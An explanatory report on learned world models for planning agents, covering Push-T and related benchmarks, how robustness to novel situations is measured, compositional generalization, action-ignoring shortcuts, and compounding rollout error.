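# How learned world models fail in unfamiliar situations, and whether simulating alternatives makes agents more robust

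## Learned world models and how agents use them

A world model is a learned function that takes the current state of an environment, s, and an action, a, and predicts the next state, s′. An agent can use it to predict the result of an action before taking it. For example, a robot arm can compare the predicted results of several pushes and carry out only the most promising one. Researchers build world models for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, partly because practice in a real environment is expensive and some mistakes there can't be undone.

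Engineers fit this function to recorded experience, with no guarantee that it will be accurate outside that experience. Many researchers still expect an agent that simulates its options to cope better with unfamiliar situations than one that simply reacts. But "simulating" covers several different activities, and evidence that one of them works is only weak evidence that the others do. An agent may simulate to choose its next action. An engineer may use a model to explain a past event by simulating what a different action would have led to. This is called a counterfactual, and it demands more of a model than a forecast does. A model can also generate artificial scenarios for training or testing another agent.

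Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *World Models*, that the term "world model" has a narrow and a broad use. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from a numerical reward, it usually means a transition function T̂(s′ | s, a) together with a predictor of the reward. The bar means that the model may return a probability for each possible next state instead of a single guess. Elsewhere, people apply the term to almost any general-purpose simulator. This report uses the narrow sense but treats the reward predictor as optional.

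The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and test hypotheses on it before acting (Mint, April 2026). Control engineers were guiding decisions with predictive models by the 1960s and 1970s, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues note in *stable-worldmodel* (2026) that most of those models were equations or simulators written by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term "world model" into machine learning in 1990, using it for the module of a control system that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) trained an agent on experience simulated by a model. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the approach in 2018 by showing that agents could learn to drive virtual cars and play video games inside simulations generated by neural networks.

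### From an image to a rollout

Push-T is a small benchmark task in which an agent, drawn as a blue dot, moves about a flat surface and pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, credit the task to Chi and colleagues and describe it as challenging because it involves a lot of contact. The dot can push the block but not grip it, and where it touches the block determines whether the block slides or turns.

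Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a compact world model on this task from camera images alone. Its first part, the encoder, compresses each colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, into a list of 192 numbers called a latent state. To check that the latent states kept the important information, the researchers trained small networks to estimate physical quantities from them. The estimates correlated at 0.99 or better with the true position of the dot and the true position and angle of the block.

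The second part is the dynamics model, or predictor, which takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. On Push-T, it receives the latent states of the last three frames, because a single frame doesn't show motion, and each prediction step covers five consecutive actions. Some systems add a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image. LeWorldModel uses its decoder only to let people view the predictions, not for planning.

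Feeding the predictor its own output produces a rollout:

```
z₁ = encoder(current image)
ẑ₂ = predictor(z₁, a₁)
ẑ₃ = predictor(ẑ₂, a₂)
ẑ₄ = predictor(ẑ₃, a₃)   ... and so on
```

The hats mark predictions. From the third line on, the model predicts from its own earlier predictions, with no new image to correct them, so small errors can grow (compounding error). During training, the predictor instead starts from the latent states of real frames, and the loss compares its next-step prediction with the latent state of the actual next frame.

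The Push-T training data consist of 20,000 expert episodes averaging 196 steps, without rewards or any description of the task. Maes and colleagues require the recorded behaviour to cover the environment's dynamics sufficiently, though it need not be good. Sufficient coverage is hard to verify.

### What the model predicts

The most literal design predicts the next image pixel by pixel. Video-based systems such as Google's Project Genie work this way. Users can walk around in the worlds it generates, though Mint reports that a session lasts 60 seconds at most before the simulation starts to break down. Pixel accuracy can be misleading when a model is used for control. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) warn in *AnyGoal* that a generated image can have a low average error and still miss a small change that the task depends on. For example, in Push-T, a model could render the whole background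 correctly but put the block slightly in the wrong place.

A second family of models predicts latent features instead of pixels. The best-known version is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, and LeWorldModel is one example. These models can collapse, which means that the encoder maps every image to the same list of numbers, so the predictor is always right but the model is useless. To prevent this, LeWorldModel's training objective adds a penalty (with weight 0.1) to the prediction error. The penalty grows when the latent states stop resembling a Gaussian cloud spread evenly in all directions. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids collapse by freezing an image encoder that others had already trained on a large image collection and training only the predictor. The Dreamer systems sit between the two families, since they predict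 in latent space but shape that space by reconstructing pixels.

MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, predicts only what its planner uses. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) describe its three learned functions. The first encodes past observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns a value (the total reward to expect from there) and a policy (a rule for picking an action). Training does not require the hidden states to match future observations. When Hamrick and colleagues added a training term that encouraged this match, the model became slightly more accurate and MuZero's behaviour stayed much the same.

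Zhou and colleagues argue that building reward prediction into a world model ties the model to a particular task. A Push-T model trained on the reward for one target pose has no obvious way to score a different pose, whereas LeWorldModel accepts any goal that can be shown in an image.

### One cycle of planning on Push-T

In model-predictive control, an agent plans a short distance ahead, acts, observes the result, and replans. A common way to search for a plan is the cross-entropy method, which starts with random guesses and repeatedly samples new ones close to the best of the previous batch. With the settings Maes and colleagues used for Push-T, one cycle runs as follows.

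1. The agent encodes the current image and a goal image, which shows the scene as it should end up.
2. It samples 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution that starts with mean zero and variance one. Each sequence contains 25 actions, in five blocks of five.
3. The predictor rolls out every sequence, five steps each, which gives 300 predicted end states.
4. Each sequence receives a cost: the squared distance between its predicted end state and the latent state of the goal image. The path in between does not count.
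5. The 30 cheapest sequences, the "elites", supply a new mean and variance for the sampling distribution.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until there have been 30 rounds. The mean of the final distribution is the plan.
7. The agent carries out the plan, takes a fresh image and returns to step 1.

In the first round, the sequences are little more than random movements, but a few push the T the right way, and the next round samples near those. By the end, the method has tried 9,000 sequences, which requires 45,000 predicted steps and takes LeWorldModel under a second.

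Here the agent carries out all 25 planned actions before using a new image, a convention that goes back to Zhou and colleagues, whereas many controllers execute only the first part of a plan. If the model misjudges a contact on the third action, the agent cannot use a new image to correct the plan until after the twenty-fifth. The search can also settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, and it works less well as the number of action dimensions grows. An alternative is gradient descent, which adjusts the actions by differentiating through the model. Wang and colleagues chose it for speed, while Zhou and colleagues got better results from the cross-entropy method.

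Agents that choose among a limited set of moves, as in a board game, usually plan with tree search. MuZero encodes the current position as the root of a tree. Each simulation moves down the tree, favouring moves that have scored well, have high probability under the policy or have seldom been tried, until it reaches a move that is not yet in the tree. The model predicts the reward, next state, value and policy for that move, and the search adds them as a new node. The search then uses the value estimate to update the average at every node along the path. After a fixed number of simulations (150 for 9×9 Go and 10 for a small maze game in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments), the agent samples its real move according to how often the search visited each option at the root.

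### Planning before acting, or practising beforehand

Both procedures are forms of decision-time planning, in which the agent runs the model just before it acts and chooses among the simulated results. Training in imagination, which Hamrick and colleagues call background planning, uses the model earlier. On Push-T, one would train a policy on rollouts from the world model until its imagined pushes bring the T to the target. At test time the policy turns an image directly into an action, without using the model or searching. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, listing PlaNet as a system that plans online and its successors Dreamer and DreamerV3 as systems that learn from imagined trajectories, DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. MuZero does both, using its search results to choose moves and as training targets for its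 policy.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a fixed policy must contain a solution to every situation by the time training ends, which is possible only if training included something similar. A planner needs only the dynamics and can work out a solution when the situation arises. Hamrick and colleagues likewise say that decision-time methods adapt quickly to new scenarios, and they expect policies trained in imagination to be as brittle as policies trained without any model. This argument assumes that the dynamics model remains accurate where the policy fails, but the model and the policy may have learned from the same recordings.

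### Measuring robustness

A higher success rate does not show that simulation has made an agent more robust. Suppose an agent without simulation succeeds 80% of the time in familiar situations and 40% of the time in new ones, and that simulation raises these figures to 90% and 50%. The agent has improved, and anyone would prefer it. But it still loses 40 percentage points on leaving familiar ground, exactly as before. The quantity of interest is a difference between two improvements:

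```
robustness gain = (success in new situations, with − without simulation)
                − (success in familiar situations, with − without simulation)
```

| Familiar, without → with | New, without → with | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% → 90% | 40% → 50% | 0 points |
| 80% → 90% | 40% → 65% | +15 points |
| 80% → 90% | 40% → 45% | −5 points |

In the last row, simulation helps everywhere, but the robustness gain is still negative. This gain also measures how much simulation shrinks the drop from familiar to new situations.

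Measuring gains in percentage points can affect the result. In the first row, simulation halves the failures in familiar situations (from 20% to 10%) but removes only a sixth of them in new ones (from 60% to 50%), so a measure based on the share of failures removed would give a negative result. Also, an agent that already succeeds 97% of the time in familiar situations has almost no room to improve there, which can make a gain in new situations look like robustness.

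The comparison also needs a fair agent without simulation. MuZero can provide one because its policy can pick moves with the search switched off. A LeWorldModel planner cannot choose actions without search, so researchers compare it with a separate policy trained on the same data. In their platform paper, Maes and colleagues report that a policy that imitates the expert solves 75% of familiar Push-T problems, while LeWorldModel with planning solves 94%. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, imitation solves 84% and LeWorldModel solves 72%. The two agents also use different image encoders, so neither gap measures the effect of simulation alone.

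Those figures cover only the half of the formula that concerns familiar situations. Tests in new situations tend to leave out the agent without simulation. Zhou and colleagues report 90% success on Push-T and 34% on a variant with block shapes absent from training, but every system in that comparison planned with a world model. Nam and colleagues come closer to the measure by scoring the same Push-T-trained models on the original task and on changed goals, with identical planning settings, but they also compare world models only with one another. The platform paper's tests with altered colours, sizes and shapes cover only planners, and LeWorldModel starts there from 50.8% with nothing altered, so those results can't be compared with the 75% for imitation. Such experiments measure how much a planner's performance falls in a new situation, but not whether an agent without simulation would have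 fallen further.

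## What makes a situation new to a world model

The robustness gain compares new situations with familiar ones, so its value depends on what counts as new. A situation is new only relative to a model's training data. Snow is new to a driving model trained only on recordings from Dubai, but familiar to one trained on recordings from Oslo. Researchers call test data out-of-distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. This label doesn't distinguish situations that a good model should predict correctly from those that no model could.

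### Five kinds of novelty

Suppose a world model has learned Push-T from expert recordings, and one thing about the task then changes.

| Kind of novelty | What differs from the training data | Example on Push-T |
|---|---|---|
| New appearance | The scene looks different, but everything moves as before | The T is red instead of grey |
| New value | One state variable leaves its training range | The T lies nearer the edge than in any recording |
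| New combination | Every part is familiar, but the parts never occurred together | The dot moves away from the T at a spot where the expert always moved towards it |
| Changed dynamics | The same state and action lead to a different next state | A command to go left moves the dot right |
| Hidden factor that never varied | Something that affects the outcome was constant in training, and the image doesn't show it | The T weighs twice as much |

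We can't fairly expect the same of a model in all five cases. Once trained, a model returns the same prediction for the same input. If the dynamics change so that the same input has a different correct answer, a model that was right before must now be wrong. Simulating more options doesn't help, and the model needs new data. When the situation is a new combination, the old rules still apply, so a model that had learned them would predict correctly.

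Hidden factors are harder to classify as new or familiar. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Unified Robot Learning* that the true state of a robot's environment includes physical variables that the robot may be unable to observe. Maes and colleagues note that a single frame doesn't show mass, density, gravity or friction. Several frames can reveal them, since a heavy T-shaped block moves less than a light one each time it is pushed. But a model can learn to infer weight from recent motion only if the weight varied during training. If every block weighed the same, the training data wouldn't show that a block that moves less than expected at one push will also do so at the next.

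Tests with altered colours and shapes can involve more than one kind of novelty. In *Generalization properties of contrastive world models*, Ramakrishnan, Cotton and colleagues found failures both on unseen colours and on unseen pairings of colour and shape.

### A maze, an elephant and a heavy load

A maze with a new layout may be a new combination of familiar parts or a case of changed dynamics, depending on the model's input. A model that receives only the agent's coordinates and has trained in a single maze may learn that the agent can't move right from a certain spot because a wall is there. Removing that wall changes the correct prediction for the same coordinates and action, so for this model the dynamics have changed. If a model instead receives a picture of the maze from above, the walls are part of the state. The new layout is then an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar pieces, and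 walls still stop the agent. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that received such a picture along with the agent's velocity. After training on random movements in as few as five mazes, the model could plan routes through layouts absent from its training data.

When a world model fails in a new layout, the cause is hard to identify. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) explains that a model can fail on a rotated grid because it never learned the dynamics in a general form, or merely because it receives coordinates outside its training support (the states, actions or combinations that occur in the training data). The paper therefore includes three tests that keep the geometry and the visited coordinates fixed and each change only one thing: the transition rule, the joint distribution of states,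 or the extent of one feature.

An elephant on a road is new in several ways to a model trained only on city driving. It looks unfamiliar, it is a type of object missing from the training data, and it doesn't move like a car or a pedestrian. The training data of a general video model probably include both elephants and roads, so for that model the scene is mainly a new combination. Whether familiar parts are enough depends on what is being predicted. An elephant blocks a lane much as a lorry does, so a model that has learned how large obstacles block traffic could get this right. But separate footage of elephants in zoos and cars in traffic doesn't show how an elephant reacts to a car horn.

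A robot arm carrying a heavier load may look exactly as it did in training. If the training loads varied in weight, the new load is just a new value of a hidden factor. The harder case is when they all weighed the same, so the factor never varied in training. *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (2026) tests the easier case using CartPole, in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. Training included masses between 0.7 and 1.3, and the test used 0.6 and 1.4. The paper therefore describes the result as extrapolation to new values of a known factor, not as the discovery of a new one. Success on this test would be little evidence that a model trained on only one mass could handle others.

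### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

New combinations are the most informative kind of novelty for judging whether a model has learned reusable rules, and Nam and colleagues built the AnyGoal benchmark to isolate them. They describe the true state as a list of factors z₁ to z_K, such as the position of the dot and the angle of the T. Only factors that varied in training count, so if the T was always grey, its colour is not on the list. Three sets matter:

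```
joint support    = every combination (z₁, …, z_K, a) that occurs in training
product          = (all values of z₁ in training) × … × (all values of z_K in training)
                   × (all actions in training)
gap              = combinations that are in the product but not in the joint support
```

"Product" is short for the product of the marginal supports. A factor's marginal support is the set of values it takes, regardless of the other factors. In a compositional shift, all the test situations lie inside the product, some lie in the gap, and the true dynamics stay the same.

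A one-dimensional version of Push-T shows why the gap causes problems. The block is at 0. The dot is at −3 or 3, and each action moves it one step left (−1) or right (+1). The expert always moves the dot towards the block.

| Dot | Action | In the expert data? | True next position | Prediction of the rule "one step towards the block" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +1 | yes | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | yes | 2 | 2 |
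| −3 | −1 | no | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | +1 | no | 4 | 2 |

Both positions and both actions are familiar, so all four rows lie in the product, and the rows marked "no" form the gap. The correct rule adds the action to the position. The rule "one step towards the block" ignores the action but also fits the expert data perfectly, so neither training error nor more recordings of the same expert can distinguish the two rules. They disagree everywhere in the gap. A neural network's architecture and the details of its training determine which rule it ends up closer to.

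Even a small gap in the training data can make a planner less reliable. Sobal and colleagues trained a planner on movements in two rooms joined by a door and tested it on journeys from one room to the other. It succeeded 79.6% of the time when about 35% of the recordings passed through the door. When it was trained on an equally large dataset that covered both rooms but had no recordings passing through the door, it succeeded 34.4% of the time. Positions inside the doorway may also have been missing from the second dataset, in which case the test included a few new values as well as new combinations.

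### How a world model can turn into a model of the expert

The shortcut in the table is an instance of a general problem, which Nam and colleagues derive as follows. Let T(z, a) be the true next state, and suppose that the expert's action depends only on the state, so that a = π(z). Every training example then has the form

```
input: z and π(z)        correct output: T(z, π(z))
```

Now define a predictor that discards the action it receives and substitutes the expert's:

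```
T̂(z, a) = T(z, π(z))     for every a
```

This predictor ignores the action it is given and forecasts what would happen if the expert were acting. It makes no errors on the training data, because the action there is always the expert's. But it can't be right for every combination of familiar state and familiar action. If two familiar actions, a and a′, have different effects in a state z, the predictor still returns the same answer, h(z), for both. It could only be right both times if T(z, a) = h(z) = T(z, a′), which would mean the effects were the same.

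Real experts are less consistent. If the expert sometimes goes left and sometimes right from the same state, a model that ignores the action can at best learn the mixture of outcomes:

```
T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da
```

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that predictors with no action input average over the behaviour in their data, which limits their use for planning. A model that has an action input but ignores it also predicts less accurately during training than it could. Using the action improves accuracy most where the expert's behaviour varies, and little where the expert nearly always does the same thing. The model will therefore probably learn to use the action in the first kind of situation more than in the second.

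This is a serious problem for a planner, because its search begins with random action sequences, most of which no expert would choose. If a Push-T model predicts for every sequence that the dot heads for the T, the planner scores them all about the same and has no basis for choosing among them. The next section discusses such predictions, called "action-marginalized" hallucinations.

### Eight new goals for four old tasks

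A change of goal can be enough to make a planner fail. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports that DINO-WM succeeded on Push-T 94% of the time when the goals came from expert recordings and 12% when they came from recordings of random movement. The scene's appearance and physics were the same in both tests. However, random movement may also leave the T-shaped block where no expert would put it, so the result doesn't show which kind of novelty caused the drop.

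Nam and colleagues controlled for this. They took four existing tasks and created eight variants with new goals, recording 400 episodes for each.

- In TwoRoom, an agent passes through a gap between two rooms. In TR-Route it follows a triangular route instead.
- Push-T has three variants. In Avoid-T, the dot must reach a corner region without touching the T. In Stack-T, it must lay the T upside down over the head of the target T. In Push-T Antigoal, the T starts near its usual target and the dot must push it away into a corner.
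- In Insert-Peg, a robot arm puts a peg into a slot. In Avoid-Peg it moves around the target box without touching the peg, and in Extract-Peg it pulls the peg out and takes it elsewhere.
- In Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube and moves it. In Cube-Hop the gripper travels and turns but leaves the cube alone. In Cube-Diagonal it grips the cube by opposite edges instead of by parallel faces.

TR-Route, Avoid-T, Avoid-Peg and Cube-Hop involve only free movement. The other four variants require contact with an object.

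The researchers then checked that each factor (or small group of factors, such as a two-dimensional position) was familiar from the training data. At least 99% of the variant's values had to lie between the smallest and largest training values, though they skipped this check for angles. At least 95% had to be no further from the training average than the 99th percentile for training values, using a distance that accounts for spread and correlation. At least 95% also had to lie where the density of training data was at or above the 1st percentile for training values. Every factor passed. A separate test combined the action and all the state variables into one list and estimated how much of each variant lay in regions that the training data covered well. This list has 4 numbers for TwoRoom and 33 for Insert-Peg, and density estimates in 33 dimensions are rough. The test also measures only whether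 combinations are rare, not whether they are absent from the training data.

Cube-Diagonal fits the design least well. The researchers themselves say it introduces a new contact regime because the grip has a different geometry. The listed variables may all have familiar values, but one could reasonably call this a new kind of interaction rather than a recombination.

Eight models were tested, all trained only on the original tasks. Five work from images. LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and the Sensorimotor World Model predict latent features, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate images. The other three receive the true state from the simulator, so they have no image encoder that could introduce errors. One uses LeWorldModel's type of predictor, another uses DINO-WM's, and the third, Toy-DriftWorld, is a small adaptation of DriftWorld. All eight plan with the cross-entropy search described for Push-T.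 The goal is the state 25 steps after the agent's starting state in a recorded episode, and the agent has 50 steps to reach it.

### Free movement transfers better than contact

The table gives the planning success of the three true-state predictors, in per cent, on the original task and then on the variant. The last column lists the predictors in the same order and shows how many times larger each one's prediction error over five environment steps was on the variant than on the original task.

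| Variant | LeWorldModel type | DINO-WM type | Toy-DriftWorld | Error relative to original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | 100 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0.05, 1.03, 0.01 |
| Avoid-T | 93 → 100 | 92 → 99 | 89 → 99 | 1.19, 1.28, 1.32 |
| Avoid-Peg | 74 → 92 | 71 → 89 | 71 → 81 | 1.45, 0.62, 0.08 |
| Cube-Hop | 30 → 95 | 21 → 58 | 25 → 79 | 14, 30, 0.06 |
| Stack-T | 93 → 71 | 92 → 67 | 89 → 54 | 476, 116, 70 |
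| Push-T Antigoal | 93 → 81 | 92 → 81 | 89 → 76 | 52, 13, 20 |
| Extract-Peg | 74 → 17 | 71 → 25 | 71 → 19 | 54, 20, 3.6 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 30 → 19 | 21 → 11 | 25 → 19 | 940, 1,026, 0.58 |

Planning held steady or improved in every free-movement variant and got worse in every variant with contact. Prediction error mostly followed the same pattern, often growing by one to three orders of magnitude under contact. Exceptions include Cube-Hop, which involves no contact but where two of the three predictors' errors became 14 and 30 times larger, and Cube-Diagonal, where Toy-DriftWorld's error fell.

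The failures under contact can't come from misread images, because these predictors don't take images as input. This suggests that the dynamics model is the cause, but some variants may just be easier or harder than the original tasks. Cube-Hop is surely easier than Cube, because the gripper only has to reach a pose and doesn't have to move the cube. This probably explains much of the rise from 30% to 95%. Extract-Peg may be harder than Insert-Peg for any model. Training predictors on the variants would have shown how much task difficulty contributes, but Nam and colleagues used the variants only for testing.

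The largest error ratios also sound worse than they are. On the original Cube task, the LeWorldModel-type predictor had an error of 0.000056, so a 940-fold increase brings it to about 0.053. Toy-DriftWorld had an error of 0.052 on the original task. If the two errors use the same scale, the LeWorldModel-type predictor became about as inaccurate in a new situation as Toy-DriftWorld was in a familiar one. The LeWorldModel-type predictor's planning success fell by 11 percentage points.

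### Working from images adds a second problem

An image can be new to a model even when every object in it is in a familiar position, so a model that works from images also needs an encoder that handles new combinations. On Avoid-T, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 84.7% to 27.3%, DINO-WM's from 74.0% to 11.3%, and DriftWorld's from 43.3% to zero. The task only requires moving a dot around an object, and the true-state predictor with LeWorldModel's architecture solved it every time. So LeWorldModel's main weakness here is probably how it represents the scene, although a predictor might also learn different shortcuts from latent states than from true ones.

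The Sensorimotor World Model scored 84.7% on Push-T and 85.3% on Avoid-T. It has the same encoder and predictor design as LeWorldModel but avoids collapse differently, by also learning to infer the action between two successive latent states. This pushes the encoder to preserve whatever the actions change. The comparison is imperfect because the models also differ in how many past frames they use, one for the Sensorimotor World Model and three for LeWorldModel. The Sensorimotor World Model also did poorly under contact, scoring 32.0% on Stack-T and falling from 70.0% on Insert-Peg to 24.0% on Extract-Peg.

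TwoRoom can test a new situation without unfamiliar images, because only the agent's position varies and the positions on the triangular route are familiar. Over 25 steps, all eight models predicted this variant more accurately than the original task. But planning got worse for three of the five image-based models: LeWorldModel fell from 89.3% to 80.7%, DriftWorld from 90.0% to 73.3% and IRASim from 76.0% to 62.0%. The other two stayed at 100%, as did planning with the true state, to within a point.

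Nam and colleagues suggest that the learned representation distorts differences that matter for control. If latent states or images that are close together can correspond to places far apart in the room, an accurate prediction may still lead to a bad choice. Similarly, Maes and colleagues found that on Push-T, the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even under strong distribution shifts.

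### Looking for the expert's habits inside the model

The collapse into behaviour prediction should leave a trace that one can measure. Nam and colleagues took states from the training data, replaced the expert's action a with other actions a′, and recorded how much the model's internal representation φ changed:

```
sensitivity(s) = average over a′ of ‖ φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′) ‖
```

A score near zero means that the action hardly affects the prediction. Each task has a fixed set of nine actions within the familiar range. On TwoRoom and Push-T, these form a simple grid of directions. On Insert-Peg, where an action consists of five motor commands, the nine actions were chosen from the recordings to move the hand to roughly evenly spaced points.

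Sensitivity was lower in regions where the expert's goal left little freedom. On Push-T, for example, an expert far from the T almost always heads towards it. The pattern fits the derivation, but it is only a correlation. The researchers also caution that low sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean wrong predictions. Low sensitivity is still suspicious on Push-T, because a dot in open space should respond to a command in the same way wherever the T is.

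The collapse need not be complete, since the true-state predictors succeeded on Avoid-T in at least 99% of attempts. A predictor that fully ignored the action would forecast movement towards the T whatever the planner proposed, so planning on that task would almost always fail.

### When recombination can succeed

Nam and colleagues give a condition under which a model can handle combinations it has never met. They divide the dynamics into regimes, such as free movement and contact, and assume that within each regime r the next value of a factor depends on only a few variables, u_k:

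```
next z_k = T_{k,r}(u_k)
```

When the dot moves freely, its next position depends on its current position and the action, not on the T. A situation can then be new as a whole while every u_k stays within its own training support. If the model's error for factor k is at most ε_k on that support, its total error in the new situation is at most √(ε₁² + … + ε_K²). With four factors and an error of at most 0.01 for each, the total error is at most 0.02, however unusual the combination.

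This greatly reduces the data a model needs. Describing Push-T takes seven numbers: two for the action, two for the dot, and three for the position and angle of the T. With ten intervals per number, there are ten million combinations to cover. The dot's free movement involves only four of those numbers, so it has only ten thousand combinations.

The condition plausibly explains the split between free movement and contact. The T's position varies between episodes, so an expert who always heads for it still crosses the same spot in many directions. The recordings therefore cover most pairs of dot position and action, which is all that Avoid-T requires. During contact, however, the T's movement depends on the combination of the contact point, the T's angle and the action. Stack-T and Push-T Antigoal probably require pushes that the expert rarely made, in which case the relevant inputs fall outside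 their training support.

*UniAction* (2026) may show an example of the favourable case in a video model. Each training sample included only one type of action, such as a force, a camera movement or a hand pose, but the trained model generated three long videos that combined several types. Moving a camera and pushing an object have largely separate effects, so combining them should be easier than simulating an unfamiliar push. The paper presents the videos as examples and does not report a success rate for combined actions.

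Covering the relevant inputs is not enough, because training must also identify which inputs are relevant. Suppose the block's position in the one-dimensional example varies between episodes. From −3 the dot now sometimes moves right and sometimes left, so every pair of position and action occurs in the data. But the rule "one step towards the block" still fits every recording. Preferring rules with few inputs wouldn't exclude this shortcut, because both rules use two inputs. The correct rule uses the dot's position and the action, while the shortcut uses the positions of the dot and the block. Having the expert occasionally move the dot away from the block would help, because a single recorded step in that direction contradicts the shortcut. The mathematical result assumes that training has found the right mechanisms and that the model can identify which regime applies.

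## How predictions go wrong outside the training data

Each step of a rollout starts from the model's previous prediction, so a mistake's effect depends on its size and on how much later predictions magnify or shrink it.

### How small errors grow

Let f(s, a) be the true next state and f̂(s, a) the predicted one. Suppose the model and the real environment start in the same state and receive the same actions, and let d_k be the distance between the predicted and true states after k steps. Two numbers limit how fast this distance can grow:

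- e is the largest error the model makes when it predicts one step from a true state.
- L is the model's sensitivity. If two states are a distance d apart, the model's predictions for them are at most L × d apart.

The error after the next step has an inherited part and a new part:

```
d_{k+1} = ‖ f̂(ŝ_k, a) − f(s_k, a) ‖
        ≤ ‖ f̂(ŝ_k, a) − f̂(s_k, a) ‖ + ‖ f̂(s_k, a) − f(s_k, a) ‖
        ≤ L × d_k + e
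```

The second line takes a detour through f̂(s_k, a), the model's prediction for the true state, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Since d₀ = 0, the limits for the first three steps are e, then e + Le, then e + Le + L²e. Adding up the series gives

```
d_k ≤ e (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = e (L^k − 1) / (L − 1)
```

When L is exactly 1, the limit is k × e. The table shows the limit for e = 0.01.

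| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

Sensitivity (L) has little effect on the limit over five steps. Over 25 steps, raising L from 0.9 to 1.1 makes the limit more than ten times larger, while halving e only halves it.

For a model that has learned the true dynamics of Push-T, L depends on what the dot is touching. In open space, two dots a millimetre apart stay a millimetre apart when they receive the same command, so L is 1. During contact with the T, L can be much larger, because a tiny difference in where the dot touches the T can decide which way the T turns. When the dot runs into a wall, different starting points lead to the same end point, so L falls below 1. LeWorldModel covers 25 actions in five predictions, which leaves fewer steps for errors to grow but makes each prediction harder.

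The formula gives an upper bound, and the actual error may be smaller because errors can partly cancel. The bound also depends on accurate values of e and L. Engineers usually estimate e on recordings that resemble the training data, but it may be many times larger in an unfamiliar situation. L is unreliable even when the real situation is familiar, because the imagined state may have drifted outside the training data, where training did not constrain the model's sensitivity. The formula also holds if L is the sensitivity of the true dynamics, but then e has to cover the model's errors in the states it imagines.

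The measured growth of prediction error varies widely across models and tasks. *SmallWorlds* (2025), a benchmark of isolated physical environments, reports that MoSim's error was fairly low over short horizons but grew exponentially over longer ones. The total error of three other models changed less with the horizon. MoSim predicts each state only from the one before it, which the paper gives as a reason for its weak ability to correct its own errors. On a task with a spinning object, errors shrank, probably because the object came to rest.

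Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, found that error grew slowly in a DINO-WM model of a simple navigation task called Wall. The mean error was 1.77 after one step, 2.37 after five and 2.83 after nine. With L = 1, the formula would have allowed the error to reach nine times its one-step value, but it grew by only 60%.

### A simulated walker on slippery ground

The formula gives an upper limit on the error but doesn't describe what the model gets wrong. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) argues that long rollouts fail because world models continue a motion smoothly without accounting for the physical constraints on it. Such a model might predict that a car braking on ice will stop as it does on dry road. The terms in the title come from mechanics, where a kinematic description of motion lists positions, velocities and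 accelerations over time, and a dynamic description also includes what produces the motion, such as mass, friction and contact.

They tested this on DreamerV3 and a simulated two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. Their measure, the imagined kinematic-consistency error (iKCE), compares each predicted state with a simple guess that the torso keeps moving up or down at its current speed:

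```
iKCE = average over the rollout of ‖ next state − constant-velocity guess ‖²
```

Real walking departs from constant velocity whenever a foot hits the ground, and slipping changes the pattern. If the model has learned the role of friction, the walking it predicts should change with friction too. The researchers varied friction over 13 levels, from 0.1 to 1.7 times the normal value. At each level, they gave the model five real observations and had it predict the rest of a 64-step (1.6-second) rollout. They compared these rollouts with the physics simulator running the same policy.

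In the simulator, the measure rose as friction fell, by about two thirds for a tenfold drop according to the fitted trend. The imagined rollouts showed no detectable trend, and two more training runs gave the same result. The walker's average reward in the simulator fell from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth. The measure did change in the imagined rollouts when the researchers added noise to the observed joint positions, so it wasn't simply insensitive to change.

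This model had trained only at normal friction, so the result could be explained by friction being a hidden factor that never varied. The researchers therefore trained another model with friction drawn at random from the whole range in every episode. Its imagined rollouts still showed no trend (slope −0.026, 95% interval −0.123 to 0.076), while the simulator's slope was −0.114 (−0.201 to −0.024). This suggests that varied data alone didn't teach the model to use friction.

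The evidence is weaker than it looks from those two intervals. The interval for the difference between the slopes includes zero, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate the model from the simulator. The five observations also cover only an eighth of a second, less than one stride, so the walker may not have slipped yet. Even a perfect model would have to predict the same thing for ice and rubber if it couldn't tell them apart from those observations. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose giving the model up to 64 observations, or the friction value itself. Either experiment would help show whether the model can't represent friction or just couldn't infer it.

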